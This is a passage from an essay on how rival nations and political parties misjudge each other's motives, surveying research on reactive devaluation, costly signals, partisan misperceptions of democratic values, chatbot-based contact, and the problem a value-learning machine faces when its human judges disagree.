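Bronfenbrenner's evidence is very informal. He had no sample and no fixed questions, and he judged for himself when two opinions were alike. The people he spoke to lived under a government that punished dissent, and they were talking to an American. The U.S. Department of State later reported the same problems with conversations at an American exhibition in the Soviet Union, where visitors were sometimes less than candid and those who struck up conversations were often more politically active than most. When researchers systematically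 surveyed Israelis and Palestinians, the two groups' views of each other's love and hate matched only roughly. The symmetry Bronfenbrenner described might also have been less exact in a systematic survey.

Two countries can hold similar views of each other without being equally wrong. The Soviet government censored the press and allowed no rival parties, so the belief that it deceived its people was better founded than the same belief about the American government. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (Baroch, 1982), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, criticizes American illusions about the Soviet Union, including the hope in the 1960s that the two systems would converge and the hope in the 1970s for détente (a relaxation of tension). Despite its title, the paper criticizes something other than Bronfenbrenner's claim that the two peoples had similar pictures of each other. That claim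 doesn't imply that their governments had similar aims.

### One proposal with different authors

Historians can rarely test whether a concession would have been judged differently if a friendlier country had made it, but experimenters can change the name on a proposal. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described a study in which pedestrians in the United States judged a plan for drastic nuclear arms cuts by both superpowers. Of those told that President Ronald Reagan had proposed it, 90 percent said it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80 percent of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent of those told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

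Approval was 10 points higher when the proposal was attributed to Reagan than when it was attributed to the analysts, and 36 points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev. Ross and Stillinger called this drop reactive devaluation. Approval could hardly have risen much above 90 percent, but most of the difference between the two leaders still seems to come from distrust of the rival rather than trust in the president.

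In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) used real proposals from the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations. Israeli Jews rated their own government's plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side. Unlike Jewish doves, Jewish hawks, who favour a harder line, also thought that a proposal attributed to a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. The hawks seem to have treated an Israeli government somewhat like an opponent.

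Discounting a proposal because of who wrote it can be sensible. Few people can work out the consequences of an arms treaty or a draft border, but the author presumably thinks the terms are good for his own side, which is a reason for caution if one side's gains are mostly the other's losses. The author's identity also affects what vague terms are likely to mean in practice. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposed them.

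People can also learn about a concession from the other side's reaction to it. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* reports that Israeli Jews rated an Israeli concession differently depending on whether a news report said the opponents had accepted or rejected it. This is partly reasonable, but if each side thinks less of any proposal the other will accept, they may reject a deal that would benefit both.

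Experiments on a current war show that nationality can affect judgments of identical acts. For *Motivated causal judgments and responsibility for civilian casualties in military conflicts*, Toshkov and Mazepus (2026) surveyed 1,200 people in Poland in July 2022, when most Poles supported Ukraine against the Russian invasion. Participants read about attacking soldiers whose strike killed civilians. In one version, the attackers hit a building by accident and without provocation. In another, the defending soldiers had moved into a building with civilians in it. In a third, civilians had moved into a building where the defending soldiers already were, and the soldiers failed to leave. The researchers also varied which side was Russian and which Ukrainian.

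In every version, participants thought the attackers had done more to cause the deaths, and were more responsible for them, if the attackers were Russian. They also judged defenders more harshly if they were Russian. Toshkov and Mazepus expected participants to blame the attackers less when the defenders had moved in among civilians, but found no significant reduction. Such details did make a difference in a separate experiment that left out the nationalities, so nationality apparently had a large enough effect to hide theirs.

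Toshkov and Mazepus conclude that there is "very little hope" of shared moral judgment in conflicts like this. That seems too strong for a study of one country whose people overwhelmingly took one side. They asked about causes and responsibility, not about what the soldiers wanted. A Polish participant could believe that a Russian and a Ukrainian gunner wanted the same thing, and still hold the Russian more responsible because he was part of an invasion. The same reasoning would apply to a Russian soldier defending a building in Ukraine.

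### Hawks, doves and costly signals

Scholars of international relations have long thought that a rival can overcome distrust by sending a costly signal, meaning an act that an insincere government would be unwilling to take. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested how Americans respond to such signals, using two survey experiments about the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Doves, who needed reassurance least, became more trusting, while hawks changed their beliefs less, so the signal widened the gap between the two groups.

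Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, a tendency to accept welcome evidence and find fault with the rest. The gap between hawks and doves would widen somewhat even without it. Suppose a dove puts the chance that Iran is sincere at 50 percent and a hawk puts it at 5 percent, and both agree that a sincere government would be three times as likely to accept the limits. If Iran accepts them, the dove's estimate rises to 75 percent by Bayes' rule and the hawk's to only 14 percent. The gap grows from 45 points to 61, though both treated the evidence identically. This divergence is milder than that of Anna and Ben, the observers of the campus protests, who came to disagree about leaders they had judged alike.

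How much a rival gives up in a concession doesn't determine what everyone will conclude from it, because each recipient has their own idea of what a hostile rival would be willing to give up.

### Why suspicion can be reasonable

A rival who plans to attack gains most when nobody expects it, so it has a strong reason to appear friendly. Friendly statements require almost no sacrifice, and the victim may discover the deception too late to respond. Soviet leaders talked of peaceful coexistence in 1956, and that autumn their troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. American officials who doubted the Soviet troop cut of 1958 could cite Hungary as a precedent.

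Wrongly trusting a rival can also do far more harm than wrongly distrusting it. Suppose that disarming when the rival is hostile would do a country nine times as much harm as staying armed when the rival is friendly. The country should then disarm only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the rival is friendly. A government that was 85 percent sure would rightly keep its army, but to observers it would seem to expect war.

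This is a strong argument for caution, but it doesn't fully support the inherent bad faith model. It shows why a government might act as if its rival were hostile, but gives it no reason to believe that the rival is hostile. A government that confuses the two will stop looking for evidence of goodwill because it thinks it already knows its rival's motives. Unnecessary distrust can also be very expensive and dangerous. Two governments that were each 85 percent sure of the other's goodwill might both go on arming for decades, and with nuclear weapons they would also risk an accident or a false alarm.

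Scholars disagree about how often rivals can escape this trap. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that some realists argue states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states end up in conflict. Their critics reply that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be credible but is still safe enough to risk. Yoder and Haynes add that there has been little empirical work on the question.

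### Acts that are hard to fake

A concession helps distinguish goodwill from hostility only if a hostile government would lose much more by making it than a friendly one would. This difference matters more than the total size of the sacrifice. Disbanding infantry is a large sacrifice for any country, but one that is switching to nuclear weapons may be glad to save the money, whether or not it means well. Giving up the equipment needed for an invasion is a real loss only to a government that might want to invade.

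In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and 10,000 tanks. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained and equipped to cross rivers under fire. The cut in men was less than half the size of the 1956 cut. But the withdrawal removed some of the forces the Soviet Union would have needed for a surprise attack on Western Europe, and Western governments could check that those forces had left.

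Bowen thinks even costly signals often fail, and that American officials believed the Soviets mainly when Soviet leaders put their own political position at risk, for instance by defying the army. He compares nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and judges that the Americans read five correctly, including the troop cuts of 1960 and 1988. Three of the four failures date from 1955 and 1956, when Dulles was in office. American officials thought weakness at home had forced the Soviets to make the disarmament offer of May 1955.

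Bowen takes one example of political risk from the talks on SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Soviets to promise to build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, began to answer, but Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, cut him off and agreed. Bowen argues that this committed Brezhnev personally and ended dissent among his colleagues.

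But a government can also stage a quarrel with its own hardliners. In 1977 William Odom, an aide to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, complained that CIA analysts kept blaming the Soviet military for misleading reasonable men in the Politburo. He called this "technique" as old as the Soviet system. If he was right, American officials who thought they saw a moderate leader taking risks might have been watching a negotiating tactic. They would have needed independent knowledge of Soviet politics to tell the difference.

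Signs that a rival doesn't know it is giving can sometimes help an opponent judge its intentions. In March 1972 the chief American arms negotiator told President Richard Nixon that the Soviet delegates were drinking less and keeping more normal hours, which the two men took as a possible sign that they were serious. The delegates probably didn't expect anyone to judge Soviet intentions by their drinking, so they had little reason to fake the change, but the method would stop working as soon as they found out.

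Even a convincing concession may reveal a rival's motives on only one issue. Carter's officials came to believe the Soviets were sincere about SALT II, but Brzezinski still thought their wider aims were aggressive, and pointed to their interventions in Africa. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, he took it as proof. Brezhnev may have sincerely wanted both to limit nuclear weapons and to install a friendly government in Kabul, and Carter could not have learned about the second aim from any concession on bombers.

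## Suspected attacks on democracy, checked against what opponents say

Voters' motives are easier to study than the Politburo's were, because researchers can check one party's suspicions against the other party's own answers. Carter's officials couldn't ask Politburo members in confidence what they wanted. In the United States, researchers have checked two common suspicions: that the other party obstructs proposals on purpose, and that it will break the rules of democracy to win.

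### Expecting the other party to be angry

In *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2019) studied how people expect the other party to react to actions by their own party. In the first experiment, 408 Democrats and Republicans read about one party trying to change a rule at the other's expense, for example by making a sitting governor from the other party disclose tax records. Some participants read that their own party was doing this and guessed how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it and rated how much they themselves disliked it.

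The guesses were much too high. Lees and Cikara report the difference as an odds ratio, which was 4.5 for dislike. If the people affected had rated their dislike at 50 out of 100 on average, their opponents would have guessed about 82. Another group exaggerated almost as much when guessing how an unnamed "Party B" would feel about the actions of "Party A", so the mistake didn't require real party labels.

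A later experiment with 536 people, matched to the national population, found a smaller error, equivalent to guessing 68 instead of 50. Participants who guessed how a member of their own party would react to the other party's action also guessed too high, by the equivalent of 8 points. So a little under half of the exaggeration seems to come from believing that partisans in general are angrier than they are, rather than from thinking badly of opponents.

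People also guessed the other side's reaction about right when the parties were cooperating and one gave something up, for instance by making an electoral redistricting board it controlled more balanced. In a version about conflicts between men and women, women overestimated how much men would dislike losing an advantage, while men were roughly right about women, who were more upset.

People infer their opponents' motives from how much they think those opponents dislike a proposal, although dislike isn't itself a motive. In a survey of 212 partisans, those who expected more dislike from the other party also agreed more strongly that its members were "purposefully obstructing the process". Obstruction doesn't easily follow from dislike, because someone can deliberately oppose a bill simply because she thinks it is unfair. Nobody asked the opponents whether they were obstructing anything, so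 the survey answers could show that people were wrong about the dislike, but not that they were wrong about the motive.

Lees and Cikara then tested whether correcting the guesses would reduce the suspicion. After 1,122 people had guessed, some saw the average rating that members of the other party had given. Those people rated the other party's obstruction about 4 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than people who saw only their own guesses again. Also showing people their own party's real ratings made no clear difference. The correction had a larger effect on people whose guesses had been less accurate, which suggests that the information itself changed their minds. A week later the researchers found no effect, but fewer people took part, and the question was about obstruction in general instead of the particular proposal.

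Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of these experiments with 10,207 participants in 26 countries, using divisions that mattered locally. Broadly across countries, people's guesses were exaggerated and correcting them helped. Lees and Cikara were among the authors, so the test wasn't fully independent, but it makes an explanation specific to the United States unlikely. Guvensoy (2025) found that Black and White people in Britain, Turks and Kurds in Turkey, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland also overestimated how negatively the other group saw them. People who had more positive contact with the other group were more accurate.

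### Expecting the other party to break the rules

In *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) report two surveys of 2,200 Democrats and Republicans from 2021, the year of the attack on the Capitol. Participants rated the importance of four democratic principles from 0 to 100: elections without pervasive fraud, equal legal and political rights, government agencies that don't punish political opponents, and investigations of officials that are free from political interference. They also guessed how important the average member of each party would find these principles.

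The averages for the guesses in this table are approximate, worked out from the differences that Pasek and colleagues published.

| Importance of the four principles | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' own rating | 90 | 91 |
| Republicans' guess about Democrats | 48 | 46 |
| Republicans' own rating | 89 | 89 |
| Democrats' guess about Republicans | 57 | 51 |

The two parties gave nearly the same answers about themselves, but each thought the other cared far less. They guessed their own side's answers almost exactly. In the second survey, strong partisans rated their own party about 46 points above the other, while weak partisans rated theirs 25 points above. If these answers are sincere, Democrats and Republicans don't realize that they want the same thing from an election.

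Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, asked 1,973 American partisans about acts instead of principles. They listed seven ways of undermining democracy, such as limiting polling stations and banning rallies. Each party expected its opponents to be willing to do about five of the seven. According to MIT's *Facing up to democratic distrust*, Democrats were willing to do 1.5 on average and Republicans 1.2, so both sides overestimated their opponents' willingness at least threefold. Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, also found that partisans of both parties overestimate opponents' support for breaking democratic norms about equally, in some cases by four to five times. These errors are much larger than the ones Puryear and colleagues found in how people judge opponents' tolerance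 for fraud and cruelty.

In both sets of surveys, people who thought worse of their opponents were more willing to break rules themselves. Pasek and colleagues measured this willingness with five statements, including one that the participant's party should redraw electoral districts to win more seats even if this may be technically illegal. On a seven-point scale, people who rated their own party 100 points above the other on the four principles scored 0.4 points higher in the first survey, and 0.8 points higher in the second, than people who saw no difference between the parties.

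That relationship is weak, accounting for about 1 and 5 percent of the variation. It was clearer among Republicans, and the two surveys together did not establish it among Democrats. Democrats had just won the presidency and Congress, so Republicans may have felt they had more to lose. Another of the five statements was about making it as hard as possible, "within the law", for the other party to govern, which is ruthless but not really undemocratic.

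### How fear of cheating could lead to cheating

Braley and colleagues call the process they have in mind the subversion dilemma. *Toward building deliberative digital media* compares it to the security dilemma, the trap in which two countries that would both prefer peace go on arming against each other. Among voters, it would work like this:

1. A voter comes to believe that the other party plans to steal the next election, often because a leader of her own party says so.
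2. She expects that if only her party keeps to the rules, it will lose and may never get another fair chance to win.
3. She therefore stops punishing her own leaders for breaking the rules, or wants them to do it first.
4. Voters in the other party see the broken rules but not the fear behind them, and conclude that her party wants to end fair elections.
5. They become readier to break the rules too, which seems to confirm what she believed at the start.

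This loop can occur even if nobody in it wants to end democracy. Each side sees its own offences as defence against the other's attacks, and can point to real offences as evidence.

The situation is closer to an assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma that Braley and colleagues compare it to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so learning that the other player is honest is no reason to be honest. Suppose instead that a voter values the possible outcomes as follows (the figures are invented).

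| | Opponents keep the rules | Opponents break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Her party keeps the rules | 10 | 0 |
| Her party breaks the rules | 7 | 4 |

If q is the probability that opponents will break the rules, following the rules is worth 10(1 − q) to her and breaking them is worth 7(1 − q) + 4q, so she does better by following them if q is below 3/7, or about 43 percent. She would want her party to cheat if she expected opponents to do five of the seven acts and took that to mean q was 5/7, but not if she learned that q was closer to one in five. If the 7 were replaced with a 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and she would want her party to cheat whatever q was.

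Real partisans are less willing to break the rules than this voter. Most expected their opponents to be willing to do about five of the seven acts, yet were willing to do only one or two themselves. They must have reasons to keep the rules whatever the other side does, such as thinking that cheating is wrong. Fear of the other party is at most part of the reason they accept some rule-breaking.

The surveys also can't show that the fear comes before the willingness to break the rules. Pasek and colleagues point out that someone who already wants her party to break the rules can justify it by deciding that her opponents would do the same. Intense dislike of the other party might also produce both the suspicion and the willingness, although Braley and colleagues found that the two were still related after adjusting for dislike, strength of party identity and extreme policy views.

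### Correcting the belief

A better test is to change what people believe about their opponents and see whether they become less willing to break the rules. Braley and colleagues asked partisans seven questions about the other party's commitment to democracy. After each question, they told some participants how members of that party had answered it in an earlier survey, for instance that most Republicans said they would never support the act. In two experiments with 2,543 and 1,848 people, those who learned the answers became more committed to democratic norms and less willing to vote for candidates who break them.

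*Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"* (Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke, 2025) found an effect in Germany 8 percent larger than the original. Willingness to undermine democratic norms fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because Germany has several major parties, the researchers had to adapt the definition of an opponent.

The largest comparison of such methods is by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They invited academics and activists to propose treatments, chose 25 of the 252 they received, and tested them on 32,059 American partisans. Only six of the 25 reduced support for undemocratic practices. Braley and colleagues' correction did best, lowering support by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of the 26.5-point average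 among people who received no treatment.

Another treatment told participants that the average opponent would not accept terrible events, such as large numbers of Covid deaths, in return for a better chance of winning the next election, but it made them slightly more supportive of undemocratic practices. Voelkel and colleagues found that different treatments backfired among different political groups, and they doubt that there was a single cause.

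Most of the benefit was also gone within two weeks. In a follow-up with 8,644 of the participants, the treatments that had reduced support for undemocratic practices retained an average of 7 percent of their original effect. Those that had reduced support for partisan violence retained 53 percent, but none had reduced it by more than 3 points. Voelkel and colleagues conclude that a single short online treatment is usually not enough, and that lasting change would probably require people to see or hear the same message repeatedly, for instance in political speeches, journalism or social media feeds.

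Outside an experiment, people would also hear objections to the message. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that a correction had no effect when followed by a reminder that opinion polls are uncertain or that other evidence conflicts with them. Such reminders are often true, and anyone who wanted people to keep believing the worst could add one to every reassuring poll.

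An average also doesn't show the minority in each party who do support violence, and voters who have seen them on the news may distrust a figure that seems to imply they don't exist. Markant, Sah and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, therefore tested charts that showed more than the average. They asked 239 Democrats and 244 Republicans to guess how much their opponents supported ten acts of violence or subversion. Some participants then saw only the opponents' average answer, some saw the average with a bar covering the middle 75 percent of answers, and some saw the average with a dot for each answer.

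Markant and colleagues expected any information about the spread of opinion to weaken the correction, but only the bar weakened it. People who saw the dots expressed the least support for violence and undemocratic practices and remembered the opponents' answers most accurately at the end of the session. A bar may look as if opinion is spread evenly along it, whereas the dots show that extremists exist but are few. A correction can therefore acknowledge the other party's extremists without becoming less reassuring.

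### Conversations with artificial opponents

A conversation can address a person's particular misconceptions, but partisans will accept unpleasant alternatives to avoid one. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, gave 608 Americans a choice between talking to an opponent about immigration for three minutes and thinking about their own death. The researchers varied the time spent thinking about death and found that people disliked the two options equally at 9.7 minutes when the opponent was human and at 5.1 minutes when a chatbot played the opponent.

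In their next study, 500 partisans spent ten minutes asking such a chatbot about its party's views on environmental policy. The chatbot's only instructions were to answer as a typical member of that party. Before and after the conversation, participants guessed how strongly the other party's members favoured environmentally friendly products, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The chatbots' answers were more extreme than those of the people they represented. Real Republicans averaged 3.73, but the Republican chatbot's own answers averaged 3.08. Real Democrats averaged 4.15 and the Democratic chatbot 4.58. Both gaps were more than half a standard deviation, so a language model playing an opponent is a poor substitute for asking real opponents.

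Even so, Democrats learned a good deal from the Republican chatbot. They had initially placed the average Republican below 3, on the side opposed to green products, so even the chatbot's exaggerated portrayal was closer to the truth than their own guesses. Republicans' initial guesses about Democrats were much more accurate. They were off by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, less than the Democratic chatbot was, and improved only a little. Such a chatbot helps people whose beliefs about their opponents are less accurate than its portrayal, but it might mislead people with more accurate beliefs.

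Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 4.3 points out of 100. In a further experiment about immigration, 67 percent of people who had talked to the chatbot chose a real conversation with an opponent over thinking about death, compared with 61 percent of people who had chatted about cats and dogs. When the researchers followed up 1,104 Democrats, the effect on warmth shrank within a week from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

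A chatbot can also play an atypical opponent. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that claimed to belong to one party or the other and either agreed or disagreed with them. The surprising combinations had the most effect. Compared with people who talked to an ally who agreed with them, those who talked to an opponent who agreed felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party and saw its views on the issue as 11 points closer to their own. Talking to an ally who disagreed also narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, but mainly by making them cooler towards their own.

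The researchers had assigned the chatbots' opinions, so people who came to see their opponents as closer weren't necessarily more accurate. People may generalize too much from one agreeable Republican, just as they may from one rioter. When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least a month later, nearly all the differences had disappeared, except that people who had met an ally who disagreed with them still saw their own party as further from them on the issue.

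Warmer feelings might not protect democracy even if they lasted. Across Voelkel and colleagues' 25 treatments, those that most reduced hostility towards the other party were only slightly more likely to reduce support for undemocratic practices (a correlation of 0.25). Three of the four treatments that increased this support also made people less hostile.

### Whether opponents' answers can be trusted

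All of these corrections rely on opponents describing themselves accurately. Lees and Cikara acknowledge that people may play down how upset they are, and Pasek and colleagues consider that partisans may overstate their commitment to democracy. For the other side's guesses to be right, Republicans would have had to exaggerate their commitment by 32 to 39 points and Democrats by 42 to 44. That is a lot of exaggeration for an anonymous survey, but saying that fair elections matter is the only socially acceptable answer. The people guessing may also have been predicting what their opponents would do rather than what they would tell a pollster, which may explain why paying for accuracy changed the ratings of love and hate.

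People can sincerely support a principle and still give it up when it conflicts with something else they want. Svolik, in *Polarization versus Democracy*, argues that voters in polarised countries trade democratic principles for their party's interests, and doubts that we can learn much from the usual survey questions about support for democracy. Voelkel and colleagues' untreated participants fit that description. Their support for undemocratic practices averaged only 26.5, but their willingness to vote for candidates of their own party who engage in such practices averaged 52.5, which is far from a firm refusal. The two scales measure different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

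A vote for such a candidate still doesn't show that the voter wants to end democracy. She may care more about abortion or taxes, or think the other candidate is worse. Her opponents, who see only the vote, can reasonably fear its consequences and still be wrong about her reasons.

She may also believe she is protecting the election. Voelkel and colleagues cite polls in which 59 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats said the most recent presidential election their party had lost was illegitimate. A Republican who thinks Democrats stole the 2020 election can rate fraud-free elections at 100 and support overturning the result for that reason. People who give the same high rating can therefore have quite different plans. *The demand side of democratic backsliding* adds that citizens understand democracy differently, and that the evidence on whether they excuse their own party's violations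 is mixed.

The choice of questions affects which party looks more dangerous. Republicans were more willing to break rules in Pasek and colleagues' surveys, while Democrats were slightly more willing in Braley and colleagues' surveys. In the megastudy, Republicans expressed more support for undemocratic practices and Democrats more for partisan violence. PsyPost's *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* describes two experiments that show how this can happen. Republicans were more tolerant than Democrats of restricting postal ballots, but no more tolerant of closing polling places. In the polling place experiment, both parties were equally inclined to excuse what helped their own side.

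The most serious difficulty is that voters don't run elections. Holliday and colleagues found that only a small minority of constituents share the views of their politicians who deny election results. But according to Voelkel and colleagues, Republicans nominated nearly 300 candidates in 2022 who had denied or questioned the 2020 result, and voters elected more than 170 of them. A Democrat who expected "Republicans" to attack the next election might have been wrong about most Republican voters but right about some of the officials they elected.

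Pasek and colleagues asked partisans how members of Congress would rate the four democratic principles. Democrats guessed 46 for the average Republican member, and Republicans guessed 42 for the average Democratic member. Nobody asked the members themselves, and their answers would be harder to believe than a voter's because politicians have more to gain from seeming principled.

What leaders say in public can still affect their supporters. One treatment in the megastudy was a campaign advertisement in which the Democratic and Republican candidates for governor of Utah in 2020 both promised to accept the election result. The advertisement reduced support for undemocratic practices and for partisan violence by about 2 points each.

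Braley and colleagues recommend that Democrats reassure Republicans about their intentions, but report that some Democrats dislike the idea because they think Republicans are the ones breaking the rules. One participant complained to the university's ethics board that the researchers were spreading Republican propaganda by showing that ordinary Republicans were more committed to democratic norms than Democrats tend to think. The researchers had reported the survey accurately, but a Democrat worried about what Republican officials would do after the next election would learn from it only what Republican voters said they would support.

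## A machine that learns values from human judges

A Democrat can decide for herself how much to believe of what Republican voters tell a pollster, but a machine that learns values from human judgments needs a rule for this, because its judges will contradict each other. Suppose its designers accept Armstrong's assumption that people's judgments of one another are evidence of what the judged person wants. The machine collects these judgments, infers each person's values and acts on them. This should work for the man running after the bus, but it is harder to do for a voter.

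### Three accounts of one voter

Carol votes to require photo identification at polling stations. The machine asks Carol, her allies and her opponents how much she wants two things, from 0 to 10: elections without fraud, and fewer votes for the other party. The state then considers posting a free identity card to every adult, which would make the rule easier to enforce but would also help many of the other party's supporters to vote. To guess whether Carol would want this, the machine subtracts her rating for fewer votes from her rating for elections without fraud. (All of these figures are invented.)

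| Whose ratings | Elections without fraud | Fewer votes for the other party | Inferred support for free cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| Her allies | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| Her opponents | 3 | 8 | −5 |

All three accounts fit Carol's vote. If the machine learns from Carol or her allies, it will report to her representative that she favours the cards, and if it learns from her opponents, that she opposes them. Averaging equal numbers of allies and opponents gives +0.5, but with two opponents for every ally the average is −1.3, so the machine's conclusion about what she wants can reverse just because different people answered.

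Real answers can differ about as much. After Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, YouGov (2016) asked each side why the other had voted as it did. The LSE Brexit blog post *Leavers have a better understanding of Remainers' motivations than vice versa* (Carl, 2018) gives the reasons voters themselves had named in the British Election Study shortly before the vote.

| Motive | Named by the voters themselves | Named by their opponents |
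|---|---|---|
| Leave voters: immigration | about 30% | 43% |
| Leave voters: sovereignty | about 30% | 8% |
| Remain voters: the economy | nearly 40% | 10% |

The two surveys asked different questions, so small differences between their results mean little. YouGov points out that some of the 43 percent of Leave voters who attributed the Remain vote to fear of change may also have meant fear for the economy. But a machine that learned only from Remain voters would estimate that immigration motivated about five times as many Leave voters as sovereignty did. If it had to choose a deal for Leave voters, it would readily give up sovereignty for tighter borders, even though Leave voters named the two about equally often.

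Carl compares four polls and concludes that Leave voters described their opponents' reasons better than Remain voters did. YouGov's figures alone don't support this conclusion, since Leave voters misjudged how much the economy mattered to Remain voters by at least as much as Remain voters misjudged how much sovereignty mattered to Leave voters. If Carl is right, the machine can't correct both sides' ratings by the same amount.

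### Whether hostility spoils the reading of motives

Armstrong discussed outgroups in the comments on his post *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*. In the post, he argues that the mental processes people use to read each other also make them see motives in the wind and the stock market, and that if these processes were weaker, people would make fewer mistakes about the weather but more about each other.

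The commenter steve2152 replied that people can also switch this machinery off, as when someone torturing a prisoner finds it painful to empathise and soon learns not to. The commenter called this dehumanisation and thought it removes the feeling that another person's suffering is bad but leaves the ability to work out what that person wants. A guard who dehumanises prisoners can still see that one of them is trying to escape.

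Armstrong disagreed. People see outgroups as coherent, free of internal disagreement and often explicitly evil, and he called this "an error, not just a reduction in social emotions".

The belief that outgroups are united is easy to check. Opponents of the Iraq War disagreed among themselves about Bush's motives, and Republicans disagreed among themselves about Renee Good's, so anyone who thought either group was united was wrong.

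Armstrong holds that goals are interpretations rather than facts, which makes it harder to say why believing that political opponents are evil is an error. In *Dehumanisation errors*, a follow-up from September 2020, he answers that a belief is an error if it departs from how people generally interpret each other, which he calls a rough "universal human theory of mind".

This definition doesn't work well for rival groups. If seeing more hatred in the other side is as common as the surveys suggest, it is part of how humans interpret each other rather than a departure from it. Armstrong could reply that the same way of interpreting people gives a kinder answer when the rivals apply it to themselves. But this shows only that the method is inconsistent, and the machine still has to choose between the answers. A rule that people's own accounts outweigh their enemies' would settle the choice, but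 that is another normative assumption.

Armstrong also offers a more practical test. He says that torturers extract less true information than conventional interrogators, which suggests that torturers misread their victims. By this standard, Carol's opponents would be wrong if they predicted that she would fight the free cards and she then campaigned for them. They might not accept that they were wrong, though, because people also think their opponents reason badly. They could say that she wanted fewer of their votes and hadn't realised whom the cards would help.

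We can't conclude much about politics from the guard's case, because the prisoner's immediate aim is as obvious as Carol's wish for the rule to pass. People dispute the further aim. The guard may think the prisoner is running off to silence a witness, while the prisoner's brother thinks he wants to see his children. So steve2152 seems right that hostility leaves much of our mind-reading intact, but that covers immediate aims, and political opponents argue about further ones.

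### Learning motives from clear examples

The commenter also doubted that anyone needs special machinery to learn what a motive is. People learn the word "doorknob" from perhaps ten clear examples. A new factory worker who hears a colleague say a machine is "flooping" learns the word by gradually noticing that a flooping machine tends to make a certain noise and have a loose belt. A learner could pick up the concept of wanting in the same way, from labelled cases such as a person in a normal state of mind who says she wants to do something, and probably does. Even aliens could learn it if they kept well away from edge cases. Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, while observers read goals into it.

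Carol is a problem for this method whoever is right about doorknobs. Suppose the machine studies a thousand clear cases, and they fit two rules equally well: "believe what people say they want" and "believe what people say they want, unless any other answer would embarrass them". The rules give different answers about Carol, who would say she wanted honest elections whatever her motive was. More clear cases won't help the machine choose between the rules. Labelled contested cases would, but the people who supply the labels are on one side or the other.

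According to steve2152, a normal person asked about an edge case will say she doesn't know and ask what the question means. People in a bitter conflict are less willing to admit doubt, like the Israelis who told Waytz and colleagues that the Palestinians' main motive was hatred. A machine that reported uncertainty would be more careful than the people it learned from, but it couldn't yet act for anyone whose motives were in dispute.

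### Choosing between the judges

If the machine believed Carol, it could learn things about her that nobody else can observe, but it might also get too favorable a picture, because people tend to flatter themselves. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, participants rated themselves 2.14 on average for being rude and 1.63 for being unintelligent, and rated the average person 3.34 for both. Carol would also have a reason to shade her answers once she knew that the machine would act on them, and some people lie outright, as Nixon did about Watergate.

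People commonly disagree with others' judgments of them, even when politics isn't involved. Self-ratings of personality typically correlate with other people's ratings at between 0.30 and 0.55, according to *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, which means the two share about 9 to 30 percent of their variation. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* describes earlier work in which judges agreed best about traits that are easy to observe and attract little praise or blame, such as extraversion. Peers also agreed with each other more than with the person they were rating. Political motives are hard to observe and attract a lot of praise and blame, so even people with no party would probably agree poorly about them.

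Outsiders, such as foreigners or independents, have less reason to take sides, but they usually know less, and much of what they know comes from people who do take sides. They can also exaggerate how far apart the two sides are, as they did in the Howard Beach study. It is hard to show that an outsider is neutral. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) compared liberal and conservative members of the public with journalists as judges of news articles. If liberals agree with journalists more than conservatives do, the journalists may share the liberals' bias, or the liberals may be better informed. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right or which group was closer to the truth.

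An average works only if the judges' biases cancel. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, analysed this problem for Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers rate proposed fact-checks. They assume that judge i gives item j the rating

r = q_j + u_i × v_j

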